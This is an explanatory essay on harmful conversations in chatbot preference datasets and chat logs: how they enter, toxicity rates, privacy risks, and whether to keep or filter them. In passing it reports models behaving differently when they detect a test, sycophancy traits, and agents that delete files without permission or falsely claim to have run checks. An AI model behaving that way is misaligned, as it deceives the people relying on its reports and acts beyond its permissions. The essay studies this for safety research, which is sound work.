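# Unsafe conversations in preference datasets, their hazards and their use in safety research

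## How preference datasets are made and how harmful conversations enter them

A preference dataset is a collection of prompts to a chatbot, each with two or more answers and a record of which answer a person preferred. Companies and researchers use these datasets to train chatbots to give answers that people like, and to rank chatbots. Many contain harmful or offensive exchanges, such as sexual stories, racist jokes and requests for help with a crime. Some publishers keep this material and mark it for safety research, some remove it or restrict who may download it, and some pay people to produce it. Which approach makes sense depends a good deal on how the material got into the dataset and how it is used in training.

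### From a choice between two answers to a trained model

The basic unit of a preference dataset is the preference pair, which consists of a prompt, two answers and a choice between them. On Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing chatbots, a user types a prompt, two anonymous models answer side by side, and the user votes before seeing the models' names. LMArena (2025), the site's operator, released 140,000 such conversations from the spring and summer of 2025. Each row holds the text of both conversations and one of four results: the first model won, the second won, a tie, or both answers were bad. Users can continue after voting, and the winning answer becomes part of the context for a new pair of models, so a harmful answer that wins a vote influences the rest of the session.

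The site asks volunteers to compare answers rather than grade them because it is hard to get thousands of strangers to grade by the same standard (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, *Chatbot Arena*, 2024). Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, paid crowdworkers to judge the answers in its dataset HH-RLHF (the letters stand for "helpful and harmless" and for the training method described below). For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), an open language model, Nvidia built safety pairs by applying its own policy rather than asking people to judge each pair. For a harmful prompt, the safe answer counts as chosen and the unsafe one as rejected, and for a harmless prompt, a needless refusal counts as rejected.

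The usual next step is to train a preference model, also known as a reward model, which reads a prompt and an answer and produces a score. Most versions rest on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns the difference between two scores into a probability. If answer A has the score a and answer B has the score b, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

where e is about 2.718. Suppose the preference model scores A at 2 and B at 1. The formula gives 1 / (1 + e^(−1)), or about 0.73, so the model expects 73 people in 100 to pick A. Scores of 4 and 1 give about 0.95, and equal scores give 0.5. Chiang and colleagues use the same formula to rank chatbots, with one score for each chatbot. A preference model applies it to single answers.

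During training, the penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's choice. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the person picked A and 1.31 if the person picked B. A surprising choice therefore changes the scores more than an expected one. Over many thousands of pairs, the model learns whatever features of an answer people tend to prefer.

The formula does not account for harm. It treats a vote for a racist joke over a polite refusal the same way as a vote for the better of two recipes. It also uses only the difference between scores, so scores of 102 and 101 give the same 0.73 probability as scores of 2 and 1. If both answers in a pair are harmful, a model trained on that pair learns which harmful answer people like better, but not whether a chatbot should have written either. The "both bad" button comes closest to an absolute judgment,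 but the two-way formula cannot represent it, so a developer has to drop those votes, split them like ties, or use a richer model. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) uses a richer model that treats all four results as separate outcomes in its analysis of 32,980 Arena votes.

Once there is a preference model, the chatbot writes many answers, the preference model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Direct preference optimization, or DPO, skips the preference model. For each answer in a pair, DPO measures how much more likely the chatbot in training is to write it than a frozen copy saved before training. The difference between the two measurements (on a logarithmic scale, times a constant) replaces a − b in the formula, and training makes the chosen answer more likely relative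 to the rejected one. Because DPO trains the chatbot directly on the votes, a developer has no preference model to test on harmful requests first. The French government runs its own comparison site, and *compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026) lists both methods as uses for the site's data.

### Votes and chat logs

A chat log records conversations with a model but does not record which answers people preferred. People easily confuse chat logs with preference datasets, partly because a well-known example of each came from the same website in the same year.

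LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Conversation Dataset Release* (2023) announced a dataset of 33,000 conversations with votes. LMSYS was the research group, largely at the University of California, Berkeley, that built Chatbot Arena. More than 13,000 users cast the votes between April and June 2023, comparing 20 models. Each record contains both conversations, the vote, an anonymous user number, the language, the time and a moderation tag, which is an automatic label for the categories of harm in a message. OpenAI's moderation tool produced this tag, and LMSYS added a second one from a toxicity classifier it had trained. The group tried to remove conversations with personal information but chose not to remove every conversation tagged as inappropriate.

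LMSYS-Chat-1M (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) is a log of one million conversations with 25 models from April to August 2023. It includes conversations from all three parts of a website where users could chat with one model, with two random anonymous models, or with two models of their choosing. The paper reports that the log contains a non-trivial amount of "unfiltered unsafe conversations" and presents this as a resource for safety research. The site also collected some votes, but the log leaves them out because the group wanted to check their quality before releasing them.

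The log shows how often people asked for harmful things and what the models answered, but not which answer the person liked, so it can't be used on its own to tell what a preference model would learn. Its counts are still a fair guide to the voting data from the same site. Chiang and colleagues report that the moderation tool flagged 3% of user requests on the Arena up to January 2024, and *EvalTree* (2025), using a later version of the tool, found toxic instructions in 4.72% of Arena comparisons.

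### Two routes in

Much of the harmful material enters preference datasets because nobody keeps it out. Chatbot Arena was free, required no registration and set no topics. According to Zheng and colleagues, its users were mostly hobbyists and researchers who wanted to try the latest models. Such users enjoy finding out what a model will refuse, and a free, anonymous site makes this convenient.

*How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (Zeng, Hasan and He, 2026) examines the 777,453 English conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M. The moderation tool had flagged 4.03% of users' opening messages and 3.25% of their later ones, so people often arrived with the request ready. The paper's own word list matched jailbreak phrases (wording meant to talk a model out of its restrictions) in 6,403 messages, but only 2,199 of these texts were distinct, so many users had copied theirs.

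Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) built *WildChat*, a log of about a million conversations with ChatGPT, by giving people free access without an account in return for their consent to publication. One jailbreak prompt that was circulating online appeared 3,903 times, from just 211 users. A few persistent people can supply a large part of the unsafe conversations in an open collection, so the share of conversations flagged as unsafe may not reflect how users in general behave.

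Harmful conversations also enter datasets deliberately through red teaming, in which people try to make a model produce harmful output in order to find its weaknesses. Some collectors pay crowdworkers to do this. For the harmlessness half of HH-RLHF, workers were instructed to draw harmful answers out of the model. Chiang and colleagues count 143 users behind Anthropic's whole dataset, compared with about 90,000 behind the Arena votes up to January 2024. The mix of conversations on an open site depends on what its visitors want. A red-teaming project can target particular harms, but its attempts come from a small group following instructions.

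### How much there is, and of what kind

Zheng and colleagues ran OpenAI's moderation tool over every message in LMSYS-Chat-1M and flagged a conversation if the tool marked any message in it, whether from the user or the model. They flagged 54,427 conversations, a little over 5% of the million.

| Category | Flagged conversations | Share of all flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 33,968 | 62% |
| Harassment | 21,167 | 39% |
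| Violence | 9,499 | 17% |
| Hate | 3,591 | 7% |
| Self-harm | 863 | 2% |

The categories overlap, and their counts add up to 69,088. Sexual content dominates, and the unsafe conversations in this log are far more often erotica than discussions of weapons or suicide. None of the five categories specifically covers fraud, hacking or drugs.

Despite its name, the "harassment" tag mostly picks up messages that don't abuse the chatbot. Zeng and colleagues had a language model judge 223 user messages that the tool had flagged for harassment or hate but that their own list of insults and threats had not matched. The model judged 8.1% of them to be hostile towards the assistant. The rest were mainly requests for toxic text, such as racist jokes.

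The flagged conversations are also unevenly spread over the models. Vicuna-33B, an open model with little safety training, and Llama-2-13B-chat, which Meta had trained to refuse harmful requests, each had around 30,000 conversations in the log. Users' messages were flagged in 7,083 of the Vicuna conversations and 831 of the Llama ones, and the models' answers were flagged in 6,721 and 53. This is probably because Llama refused more often and because people who wanted explicit text went to models that would write it. Zeng and colleagues find good evidence for the second explanation. The share of opening messages flagged for harassment or hate ranged from 0.20% to 7.03% depending on the model, and users wrote those messages before seeing any reply. They add that the log does not separate random pairings from chats in which users picked the model, so it cannot be used to determine exactly how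 the sorting happened.

### Who starts it

The most direct evidence on whether users or models start the toxicity comes from *Exploring Human-LLM Conversations* by Schneider, Casanova Flores and Kranz (2024). They removed duplicates and scripted prompts from the English part of LMSYS-Chat-1M, then randomly drew 500 conversations in which at least one message scored 0.25 or more on the moderation tool's 0-to-1 scale. In each conversation, they found the most toxic message and read the messages before it to see what had led to it.

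Users caused most of the toxicity in these conversations. Some demanded toxic content outright, so the model could not follow the instruction without producing it. Others provoked it, for example by telling the model to play a pirate who was allowed to insult people. Users also swore at models that had refused them or answered badly. Models very rarely produced toxic content unprompted.

In a middle group of conversations, the user only hinted at harmful content. One user asked for names for a newsreel company covering the Battle of Midway, then for funnier ones, and the model offered "Sink the Japanese". The user had not asked for an offensive name, and the model could have made many harmless jokes instead.

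The finding is credible within limits. The sample came only from messages that the tool had scored highly, so it excluded any harmful exchange the tool missed. The tool would not register subtle harm from a model, such as bad medical advice in a friendly tone, as toxicity. Most of the models were small ones from 2023. Schneider and colleagues suggest that strict regulation of chatbots does not seem necessary, provided users do not set out to abuse them. The data do not support such a broad claim, partly because knowing who asked for harmful content does not settle whether the model should have complied.

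The amount of harmful text in the answers depends heavily on the model. In WildChat, toxic chatbot messages outnumbered toxic user messages in April and May 2023. After June the order reversed and the chatbot's rate fell sharply. Zhao and colleagues attribute this mainly to an update OpenAI made to its models on June 27. A chatbot can have the higher rate even when users start nearly all the toxic exchanges, because once a user has started an explicit story, a harmless message like "tell me more" is enough to continue it.

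On an open platform, the person who makes a request also votes on the answers. If someone asks for a racist joke and one answer tells one while the other declines, the dataset records that person's choice like any other.

### Unsafe, toxic, offensive, flagged

Writers on these datasets often treat the four words as synonyms. They come apart in just the cases that cause trouble.

A flagged conversation is one that a moderation tool marked, sometimes wrongly. In a conversation about JavaScript, for example, a user asked how to "remove these children", meaning elements of a web page, and the tool scored the message as toxic. Schneider and colleagues judged 4.6% of the conversations they read to be clear errors of this kind.

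"Toxic" describes wording that is hostile, hateful or sexually explicit. Another user in the same log asked the model to act as a toxicity detector and rate messages from 0 to 9. The instructions used a racial slur to explain what deserved a 9, and the messages to be rated were obscene. The text is clearly toxic, but the task is content moderation, so a model that refused it would fail someone trying to keep a forum civil.

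Readers disagree about what is offensive. One flagged message called Japan a backward country in human rights, with severe discrimination against women. Some readers will take that as an insult and others as fair criticism. Schneider and colleagues put such cases, 3.4% of their sample, in a separate category for messages that are toxic only in some contexts.

"Unsafe" makes sense only relative to a stated policy about what users may ask and models may answer. Violent fiction is the standard hard case. The instructions Zheng and colleagues used to train their own moderation model defined violence as content that "depicts death, violence, or physical injury". A battle scene in a war novel meets that definition but would pass under a policy concerned with harm to real people. In contrast, nearly any policy would prohibit a calm request to continue a sentence about how to kill a neighbour and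 get away with it. The request contains no slurs or obscenity, and the 2023 moderation tool did not flag it.

54,427 is therefore the number of conversations the tool flagged. The number of unsafe conversations may differ, depending on whose policy applies and how many conversations the tool missed or wrongly flagged.

### Rates from one collection do not carry over to another

In *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling*, Suh and Chang (2026) give strong reasons not to treat the 5% from LMSYS-Chat-1M as a general estimate of how much unsafe material people produce. They sampled 50,000 English conversations from each of seven collections: two releases of WildChat, LMSYS-Chat-1M, the 2025 Arena votes, HH-RLHF, and two sets of conversations that users had shared publicly (ShareGPT and ShareChat). They deleted marks that would reveal the source, such as name placeholders,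 and hid the assistant's replies. Then they trained a simple classifier to identify which collection a conversation came from.

The classifier identified a conversation's source dataset correctly 53.3% of the time, compared with 14.3% for guessing. HH-RLHF was the easiest to identify. The classifier placed 86% of its conversations correctly and, in a two-way test, distinguished it from the 2025 Arena data with 96.5% accuracy. Even LMSYS-Chat-1M and the 2025 Arena votes, which come from the same platform two years apart, could be told apart with 77.4% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

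Adjusting for topic corrects little of this, because the usual categories miss most of what makes the collections different. Suh and Chang chose subsets from three pairs of datasets that matched in topic, kind of task, how users followed up and length, and accuracy at telling the datasets apart fell by only 3 to 6 points. They do not say which cause matters most, since recruitment, payment, filtering and dates all vary together, and they do not identify any collection as representative.

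The rates of harmful material differ between collections, and even their ranking is inconsistent. Zhao and colleagues ran OpenAI's moderation tool over users' messages in several datasets. Suh and Chang had a language model label whole conversations by topic, including "adult and illicit content".

| Dataset | User messages flagged (Zhao and colleagues) | Conversations with adult or illicit content (Suh and Chang) |
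|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 6.05% | 4.6% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 3.08% | 10.4% |
| ShareGPT | 0.16% | 1.8% |

WildChat has about twice the rate of LMSYS-Chat-1M in one column and less than half in the other. This is partly because one column measures messages and the other measures English conversations. Zhao and colleagues also sampled only 1,000 examples from LMSYS-Chat-1M, but Zeng and colleagues get a similar rate, 3.65%, from all the English user messages, so sample size is not the main cause. A likelier cause is that the columns use different versions of WildChat. Suh and Chang started from 837,989 conversations, while the WildChat paper describes 1,039,785. Suh and Chang note that the public version of the later, larger WildChat release had been filtered for toxicity, and the missing fifth of the earlier release may well have been removed in the same way.

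Sites with the same voting format can also have different flag rates. The French government's site uses the same blind comparison as Chatbot Arena and doesn't require an account, but schools and universities use it widely, and science, technology and education make up about a third of its topic labels. The flag rate among hobbyists and researchers trying out models in 2023 is therefore a poor predictor of the rate among French pupils in 2026.

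How conversations were collected matters most when a model trained on one dataset is used on another. Suh and Chang trained simulated users on each of the seven datasets and tested how well they predicted real users' messages in the others. The simulated user trained on HH-RLHF did worst on all six others. The test covered messages to chatbots in general, not harmful requests specifically. Still, it gives some reason to doubt that the messages 143 crowdworkers wrote under instruction are much like those of anonymous visitors who want something a chatbot is supposed to refuse.

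## The case for keeping harmful conversations and flagging them

LMSYS left flagged conversations in the 33,000 Arena votes it published in July 2023 so that outside researchers could study moderation and how safe chatbots are in real use. If a publisher deletes whatever its tool flags, moderation becomes very hard to study, because nobody else can see which harmless conversations the tool flagged by mistake. LMSYS published its own toxicity tags as an example of this kind of work.

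Its attempt to remove personal information is consistent with this policy, because a tag can warn researchers that a conversation contains a racist joke but doesn't protect a person whose phone number is in the file.

LMSYS warned in its release announcement that the dataset "is not intended for training dialogue agents without applying appropriate filtering measures." It also disclaimed responsibility for the outputs of models trained on the data and made users responsible for obeying the law. In the same announcement, LMSYS suggested using the votes for RLHF, so it expected people to train chatbots on the data, provided they filtered it first.

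Zheng and colleagues also kept and flagged the harmful conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a dataset of one million conversations. They left in duplicates and low-quality conversations too, because they wanted the dataset to reflect what people really typed into the site.

### Why a publisher would keep them

The case for keeping harmful conversations starts from the claim that real misuse differs from the harmful requests researchers invent. People who write tests cover only the harms they think of, and they phrase the requests in their own way. Models also sometimes detect that an artificial prompt is a test and behave differently.

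The best evidence on this comes from OpenAI. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message and had a newer model write the next answer. They compared the rate of bad answers with the rate in actual use after the newer model's release. They did the same with OpenAI's "challenging prompts", which are users' messages that had made earlier models misbehave. In 13 cases, the frequency of a type of prohibited content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 after a release. The ordinary conversations predicted the direction of the change in 12 of these cases and the challenging prompts in 7, which is about as good as guessing. The newer models also showed signs of recognising a test far less often with ordinary conversations than with traditional test prompts.

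The forecasting result supports the argument less directly than it might seem, because the challenging prompts also came from real users. It shows that testing only on the worst requests makes forecasts less accurate, but it is little evidence about invented requests. Thirteen cases is also a small sample. For GPT-5.4, the only model with forecasts fixed in advance, assuming that nothing would change did about as well overall, and the ordinary conversations gave the better estimate in only 11 of 20 categories. Still, the result is a decent reason to publish conversations in the proportions in which they occurred, since deleting the harmful ones distorts a sample just as picking them out does.

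Companies hold by far the largest record of real misuse, and they rarely share it. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to competition and the proprietary nature of the data. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) cite privacy in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, a post on OpenAI's research blog. Outside researchers therefore depend on open collections, and if those leave out harmful conversations, they have little other evidence of real misuse to study.

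Sheahan and Carroll also tested whether an open collection is a good enough substitute. They sampled roughly 100,000 WildChat conversations, had five recent OpenAI models write new final answers, and had one of the five, GPT-5 Thinking, grade all the answers for 19 kinds of failure. Eleven of these involved prohibited content, such as self-harm, extremism and sexual content. They then compared the failure rates with those in ChatGPT itself. For three of the models, the WildChat estimates were off by a factor of about three on average, even though the conversations were two to three years old. The errors were about 37 times larger for failures connected with tools and long tasks.

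A factor of three is useful when the rates themselves range over a factor of 10,000. The result clearly favours publishing real conversations, but it is less clear whether it favours publishing the harmful ones. Sheahan and Carroll describe their source only as a million conversations and do not say whether their copy included those that the public version of WildChat leaves out as toxic. If it did not, a filtered log was good enough for their purpose.

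If a publisher flags harmful conversations instead of deleting them, each project can remove the ones it doesn't need. Users can't restore rows that the publisher has deleted. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026), a study of how chatbots fail people in everyday use, started from 478,498 English conversations in WildChat. It used the tags supplied with the dataset to drop adversarial and explicit conversations, then sampled 100,000 of the rest. A study of abuse would need the conversations that this one dropped. Removing them before publication would make the abuse study impossible and save the everyday-use study very little work.

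### Whether a warning is enough

One objection to flagging harmful conversations instead of removing them is that someone can download the votes, ignore the warning and train a chatbot on all of them, including those on racist jokes.

How well the reply works depends on who is using the dataset. A careful developer can drop the tagged rows with a line or two of code, so the tag is more useful to them than the warning. Someone who wants a chatbot that writes hateful or explicit text gains little from the dataset. Most of the flagged conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M are sexual, and the open models of 2023 would write such text on request, so removing it from a research dataset would not have made it hard to get.

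The reply is weakest for well-meaning developers in a hurry. Zheng and colleagues trained two small chatbots on parts of their log to show that it was good training material. They trained one on 45,000 conversations with OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, and the other on 39,000 conversations with open models that users had voted for. They describe choosing these conversations by model and by vote but do not mention a safety filter, though they may have applied one. If the people who built the log could omit this step from their description, other developers could easily skip it when training. Even developers who drop every tagged row will train on whatever the tool missed, which Zheng and colleagues expected to be a fair amount.

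A tag makes it easier to use the data responsibly, and a warning makes it harder for users to claim they didn't know what the data contained, but neither prevents misuse. That risk seems acceptable for erotica and offensive jokes, which make up most of the material, but not for content that does serious damage just by being available. Publishers who favour keeping harmful conversations generally accept that such content needs stricter treatment. LMSYS tried to remove personal information, and a newer collection described below also withholds material that sexualises children.

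### What researchers did with the material

Zheng and colleagues used the harmful conversations to compare how readily the models of 2023 produced harmful text. For each model, they counted "attempts", conversations in which OpenAI's moderation tool had flagged a user's message, and "successes", conversations in which it had flagged an answer. They also built a small benchmark from the top five jailbreak attempts on each of ten models. They gave all 50 to several models and ran the tool on the answers.

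| Model | Conversations with a flagged user message | Conversations with a flagged answer | Flagged answers on the 50-conversation benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-33B | 7,083 | 6,721 | not tested |
| Vicuna-13B | 15,925 | 13,463 | 66% |
| Alpaca-13B | 3,043 | 2,112 | 74% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 175 | 94 | 34% |
| GPT-4 | 368 | 109 | 34% |
| Claude-2 | 78 | 18 | 18% |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 831 | 53 | 16% |

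In the log, Vicuna-33B has 95 flagged answers for every 100 flagged requests, and Llama-2-13B-chat has about 6. These ratios are rough, partly because the tool could flag an answer in a conversation where it had flagged nothing the user wrote. People also brought different requests to different models. GPT-4 has about 30 flagged answers per 100 flagged requests in the log and GPT-3.5-Turbo has 54, but the two tie on the benchmark, where both got the same 50 conversations. Each conversation on the benchmark counts for two percentage points, so Claude-2 and Llama-2 differ by a single answer.

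"Success" in these figures means only that a tool flagged the answer. The tool had no category for fraud, so it would probably miss a calm explanation of how to commit it, but it might flag a refusal that repeated a slur. The figures are best read as a rough measure of how often each model wrote explicit or abusive text. They do show that safety training made a large difference, and that ordinary visitors to a website got flagged answers from the best commercial models of the day. All of these models are now obsolete, and their rates are a poor guide to current ones.

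Zheng and colleagues also trained a moderation model on the flagged messages. The conversations in ToxicChat, a dataset for testing toxicity detectors, came from the website too.

Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) later used the log to look for conversations that would damage a model trained on them. The paper describes how to find patterns of activity inside a language model that go with a character trait, such as "evil", sycophancy (insincere flattery) or a tendency to make things up. Given a description of the trait, an automatic procedure writes prompts that bring out the trait and prompts that bring out its opposite. The persona vector is the difference between the model's internal activity in the two cases. Adding the "evil" vector to that activity while the model answers makes the model talk about unethical acts, which is good evidence that the vector influences the trait and doesn't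 just accompany it.

The researchers then estimated how far each conversation in LMSYS-Chat-1M would push a model along a given vector. To check the estimates, they trained models on high-scoring, low-scoring and randomly selected conversations. Models trained on high-scoring conversations showed more of the trait than those trained on random ones, and those trained on low-scoring conversations usually showed less. This held even after a language model removed the conversations that openly displayed the trait. Some of the remaining conversations looked harmless. Requests for romantic or sexual roleplay tended to score high for sycophancy, and answers to vague questions taught the model to make things up.

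This result supports publishing messy, real conversations, since researchers probably wouldn't have thought to write vague questions as a test of dangerous training data. But none of the moderation tag's categories covers an answer to a vague question, so a developer could follow LMSYS's warning, delete every flagged conversation and still end up with a model that invents facts. The experiments used two small open models, and larger ones might respond differently to the same data.

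Of the 2026 safety studies, Zeng and colleagues' analysis of user hostility depends most directly on LMSYS's decision to keep the flagged conversations. Because LMSYS had run the same tool over every message, Zeng and colleagues could also use the tags to compare 24 models without worrying that each had a different detector.

They found that users were more likely to turn hostile after the chatbot apologised. This was true within 20 of the 23 models they could test, and it held for both the moderation tags and their own word list. Across models, however, those that apologised most drew the least hostility after their answers. Apologies often follow mistakes, and the mistakes may be what annoys people, so the first finding does not show that apologies cause abuse. They also found that jailbreak attempts cluster in a user's opening message, while insults and threats build up as the conversation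 goes on. After correcting for their detectors' errors, they estimate that users mistreat the assistant in 0.90% of their messages, compared with the 5% that at least one detector marked. Removing the flagged conversations from the log would have removed much of this hostility and left a biased sample of it.

### How the Arena's policy changed

The Arena's later releases moved away from keeping harmful conversations and flagging them, although there was no single announcement of a new policy. In March, LMSYS (2024) promised to keep sharing data periodically, after removing personal information. That same month, Chiang and colleagues said they flagged unsafe conversations to prevent misuse, whereas in 2023 the stated reason had been research.

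*VisionArena* (2024), a release of 230,000 conversations about images, moderated votes more strictly than ordinary chats. It ran OpenAI's moderation tool on users' text in all the conversations with votes and discarded anything that broke the rules. In chats where the user had picked the model, it applied the tool only to commercial models, as those companies' policies required. It left requests to open models unmoderated so that people could analyse them later. Researchers could therefore still see some of what people asked for, but had little chance of seeing which harmful answers they preferred.

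*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) tests how well preference models predict people's votes, using 16,038 pairs from a sample of 50,000 Arena comparisons. It excludes conversations that a moderation tool flagged as potentially harmful. This is sensible if the aim is to measure whether a preference model recognises good code or good writing. But a preference model can do very well on the benchmark without anyone learning how it scores answers to harmful requests, which matters a great deal if a developer uses it to train a chatbot.

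The release of 140,000 votes in July 2025 is harder to classify, because it is unclear from the announcement whether LMArena removed the harmful conversations or kept them without marking them. LMArena's list of the main fields includes tags for mathematics, creative writing, hard prompts, instruction following and code, but no moderation tag, and the announcement does not discuss unsafe content. The file had 135,634 records when Suh and Chang used it, but the difference is not evidence of filtering, since LMArena may have rounded the number up.

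If LMArena removed the harmful conversations, researchers can't use the dataset to study how people vote on them. If it kept them, it dropped the tags and warning that made keeping them defensible under the 2023 policy. A researcher can run a moderation tool over the file fairly easily, but a developer who sees no tag or warning has less reason to think of doing so.

Arena, formerly LMArena, releases a fraction of its data after removing "personal and sensitive data", according to its policy page *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated in April 2026. "Sensitive" probably does not mean harmful, because the page's example of a removal tool is a Google service for finding private information. Arena's FAQ adds that it withholds full conversation logs for privacy and methodological reasons, although the 2025 release contained full conversations.

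Arena does its own safety research on data it holds. In October 2026, it published an Alignment Index comparing 27 models over 90,000 sessions in which AI agents did real tasks for users. Arena found that newer generations behaved better, but that even leading models sometimes deleted files without permission or claimed to have run checks they had not run. WildChat's short chats are worst at predicting these kinds of failure. The index draws on Arena's own agent sessions, not on the votes it has released, so the 2023 argument about companies' logs applies to Arena too. Outsiders need records of real use to check such findings, and a company again holds those records.

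### A new collection built to include toxic output

Some researchers have responded by collecting harmful conversations elsewhere. *sharetrawl* contains 244,484 conversations that people had published through the share links of ChatGPT, Grok, Gemini and six other services. Its maintainers update it weekly and approve each request for access by hand. They say they built it because public chat datasets run 6 to 12 months behind current use, and because toxic output is often removed from them, which makes it hard to study harm in real use or to test monitoring tools on realistic cases.

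The collection does appear to be more current. The September 2026 version lists 104,778 conversations under that year, although the maintainers use the capture date when a conversation's own date is unknown. Of the conversations that language models scored, they labelled 6.15% as harmful, close to the share in LMSYS-Chat-1M, but the mix of categories is very different. About 84% of the flagged conversations are labelled "misinformation" and 13% "sexual", whereas sexual content made up 62% of the flagged conversations in the 2023 log. Much of this difference probably comes from the labels, since the 2023 tool had no category for misinformation. The newer scheme also has categories for hacking and for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, which are closer to what safety researchers now worry about.

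Like LMSYS, the maintainers keep harmful conversations and label them, but they make an exception for child safety. An automatic screen runs before every update, and the maintainers withhold any conversation for which it returns no result.

The log has no votes, so it cannot replace the Arena data for studying preferences. It is also a poor guide to how common harmful use is because, as its maintainers point out, people share conversations that are interesting, funny or outrageous. The flag rate ranges from 2.28% for Perplexity to 10.37% for Grok, and some of that difference may reflect what each service's users choose to share.

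*sharetrawl* had weaker consent from its users than LMSYS did. Visitors to the LMSYS site had to accept terms that allowed the release of their conversations, whereas the people in *sharetrawl* had only made a link public, perhaps to show one friend. Anyone who objects has to find their conversation in the collection and ask for its removal.

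## The case for filtering them out or restricting access

The case for removing harmful conversations starts with the publisher's limited control over a dataset after release. LMSYS could put a warning in its announcement, but it could not monitor what people trained on the 33,000 Arena votes or delete the copies they had saved. If circulating some conversations would hurt people, a publisher can reliably prevent that harm only before release.

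Researchers often train models on data that others published for study. Suh and Chang list projects that trained simulated users on ShareGPT, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat. ToxicChat has been used for something further from its original purpose of testing toxicity detectors. In *ERPO*, Feng, Ding and colleagues (2025) describe it as a dataset for fine-tuning chatbots and train on 1,000 of its toxic examples. This use is unlikely to draw objections because they wanted to make chatbots safer, but it shows that a dataset's stated purpose does little to limit how others use it. People can also use harmful pairs to weaken a model's safeguards.

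### What people tell a chatbot

Many of the conversations are private, whether or not they are offensive. For *Trust No Bot* (2024), Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues sampled 5,000 English conversations from WildChat, taking only one per internet address so that heavy users would not dominate. WildChat's makers had already run a tool to remove personal information, but a second, commercial detector still found some in over 70% of queries. Almost 15% touched on a sensitive subject that such detectors don't look for, such as sexual preferences or drug use.

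The 70% figure overstates the danger. Most of the detections were names of people and organisations, and WildChat contains a lot of fiction, so many of the people may not exist. The detector also flagged some computer code as web addresses. But when Mireshghallah and colleagues checked the rarer categories, such as email and postal addresses, almost all the detections were correct and many of the details belonged to real people. Users had pasted in recommendation letters, work emails and, in at least one case, a passport number. Personal details appeared in 48% of translation requests, probably because people often need translations of real documents.

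Two later studies count different things, so their percentages cannot show whether people have become more or less careful since 2024. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) finds personal information in 34.5% of messages, although only 1.5% stated an age and 0.3% a gender. People revealed most of this information through context, such as a remark about their job. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) reports that about 21% of 179,057 ChatGPT conversations contained personal health information, according to an automatic classifier. At similar rates, a log of a million conversations would contain personal details in hundreds of thousands of them.

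A toxicity filter does little to protect privacy. A visa application full of personal details isn't toxic, so it stays in the log. Privacy is therefore a stronger reason to restrict access to the whole log than to delete the flagged conversations. Still, users have more to lose from being identified in the flagged conversations. Mireshghallah and colleagues found that requests for explicit stories were frequent and that the same user often made them repeatedly, and they warn that exposure could embarrass or seriously harm the user.

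### Whether masking names protects people

Publishers usually replace names and contact details with placeholders, but to very different degrees. Suh and Chang found name placeholders in 28.2% of the LMSYS-Chat-1M conversations they examined, and privacy placeholders in only 0.8% and 1.3% of those from two WildChat releases. Heavy masking makes the data less useful for safety research. If a placeholder replaces the name in a request for insults about someone, a researcher can't tell whether the target was a head of state, a former partner or a cartoon character.

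Masking also leaves other clues in place. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) built 822 artificial interviews about people's work, each based on web pages about a real person. They removed direct identifiers and asked AI models to name the person. The five strongest set-ups, all with web search, succeeded for 47% to 48% of the interviews. Wen and Li then masked the remaining names of people, places and organisations in a sample of the interviews that models had solved. At least one model still identified the person in 85.3% of that sample.

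That percentage applies only to people whom models could already identify, all of whom had advertised themselves on Reddit with links to their own pages. Ordinary chatbot users are harder to identify. When Wen and Li examined 1,250 real interviews that Anthropic had anonymised and published, they could verify a match for 43, or 3.4%. The risk is likely to grow, because the work is getting easier. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) reports that an AI agent can do what would take a human investigator hours. A publisher who judged a log safely anonymous in 2023 could not have tested it against such agents, and the log is still in circulation.

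The most direct test of re-identification from chat logs comes from Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026), in *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* They sorted WildChat conversations by date and gave an imagined attacker the older three quarters, grouped by user. The attacker then had to match conversations from the newest quarter to the right earlier user. The attacker correctly matched at least one conversation for up to about 10% of returning users, at a setting that also wrongly matched 10% of new users to earlier ones. This is well above chance, because each correct match meant picking the right person out of hundreds. The typical conversation had only 45 words from the user, and rewriting the text to disguise its style made almost no difference.

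The test concerns linking two conversations by the same person, not finding that person's name. But the public WildChat files already make much of this linking possible. They include a scrambled version of each user's internet address and some browser details, which Pham and colleagues used to group conversations by user. Someone who recognises a person from a cover letter could then look up that person's other conversations, including any explicit ones. This is much harder in LMSYS-Chat-1M, which has no user identifier (Kireyev 2026, *RAW*). WildChat's identifiers are also useful for safety research, since they revealed how few people had sent the dataset's much-copied jailbreak prompt.

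### What users agreed to

The Allen Institute for AI asked WildChat users to consent twice to the publication of their conversations, according to *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026), but users can't consent for the other people they mention. A professor who pastes in a recommendation letter, or a man who asks whether his girlfriend is cheating, discloses details about someone who never saw the consent form.

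Anyone who browses Arena's site accepts its *Terms of Use Agreement* (2026), which grants Arena a "perpetual, irrevocable" licence to copy, distribute and earn money from what they write. The terms also forbid sexual, violent and offensive content and personal information such as medical details. Someone who asks for an explicit story therefore breaks the terms but still gives Arena a licence to publish the request.

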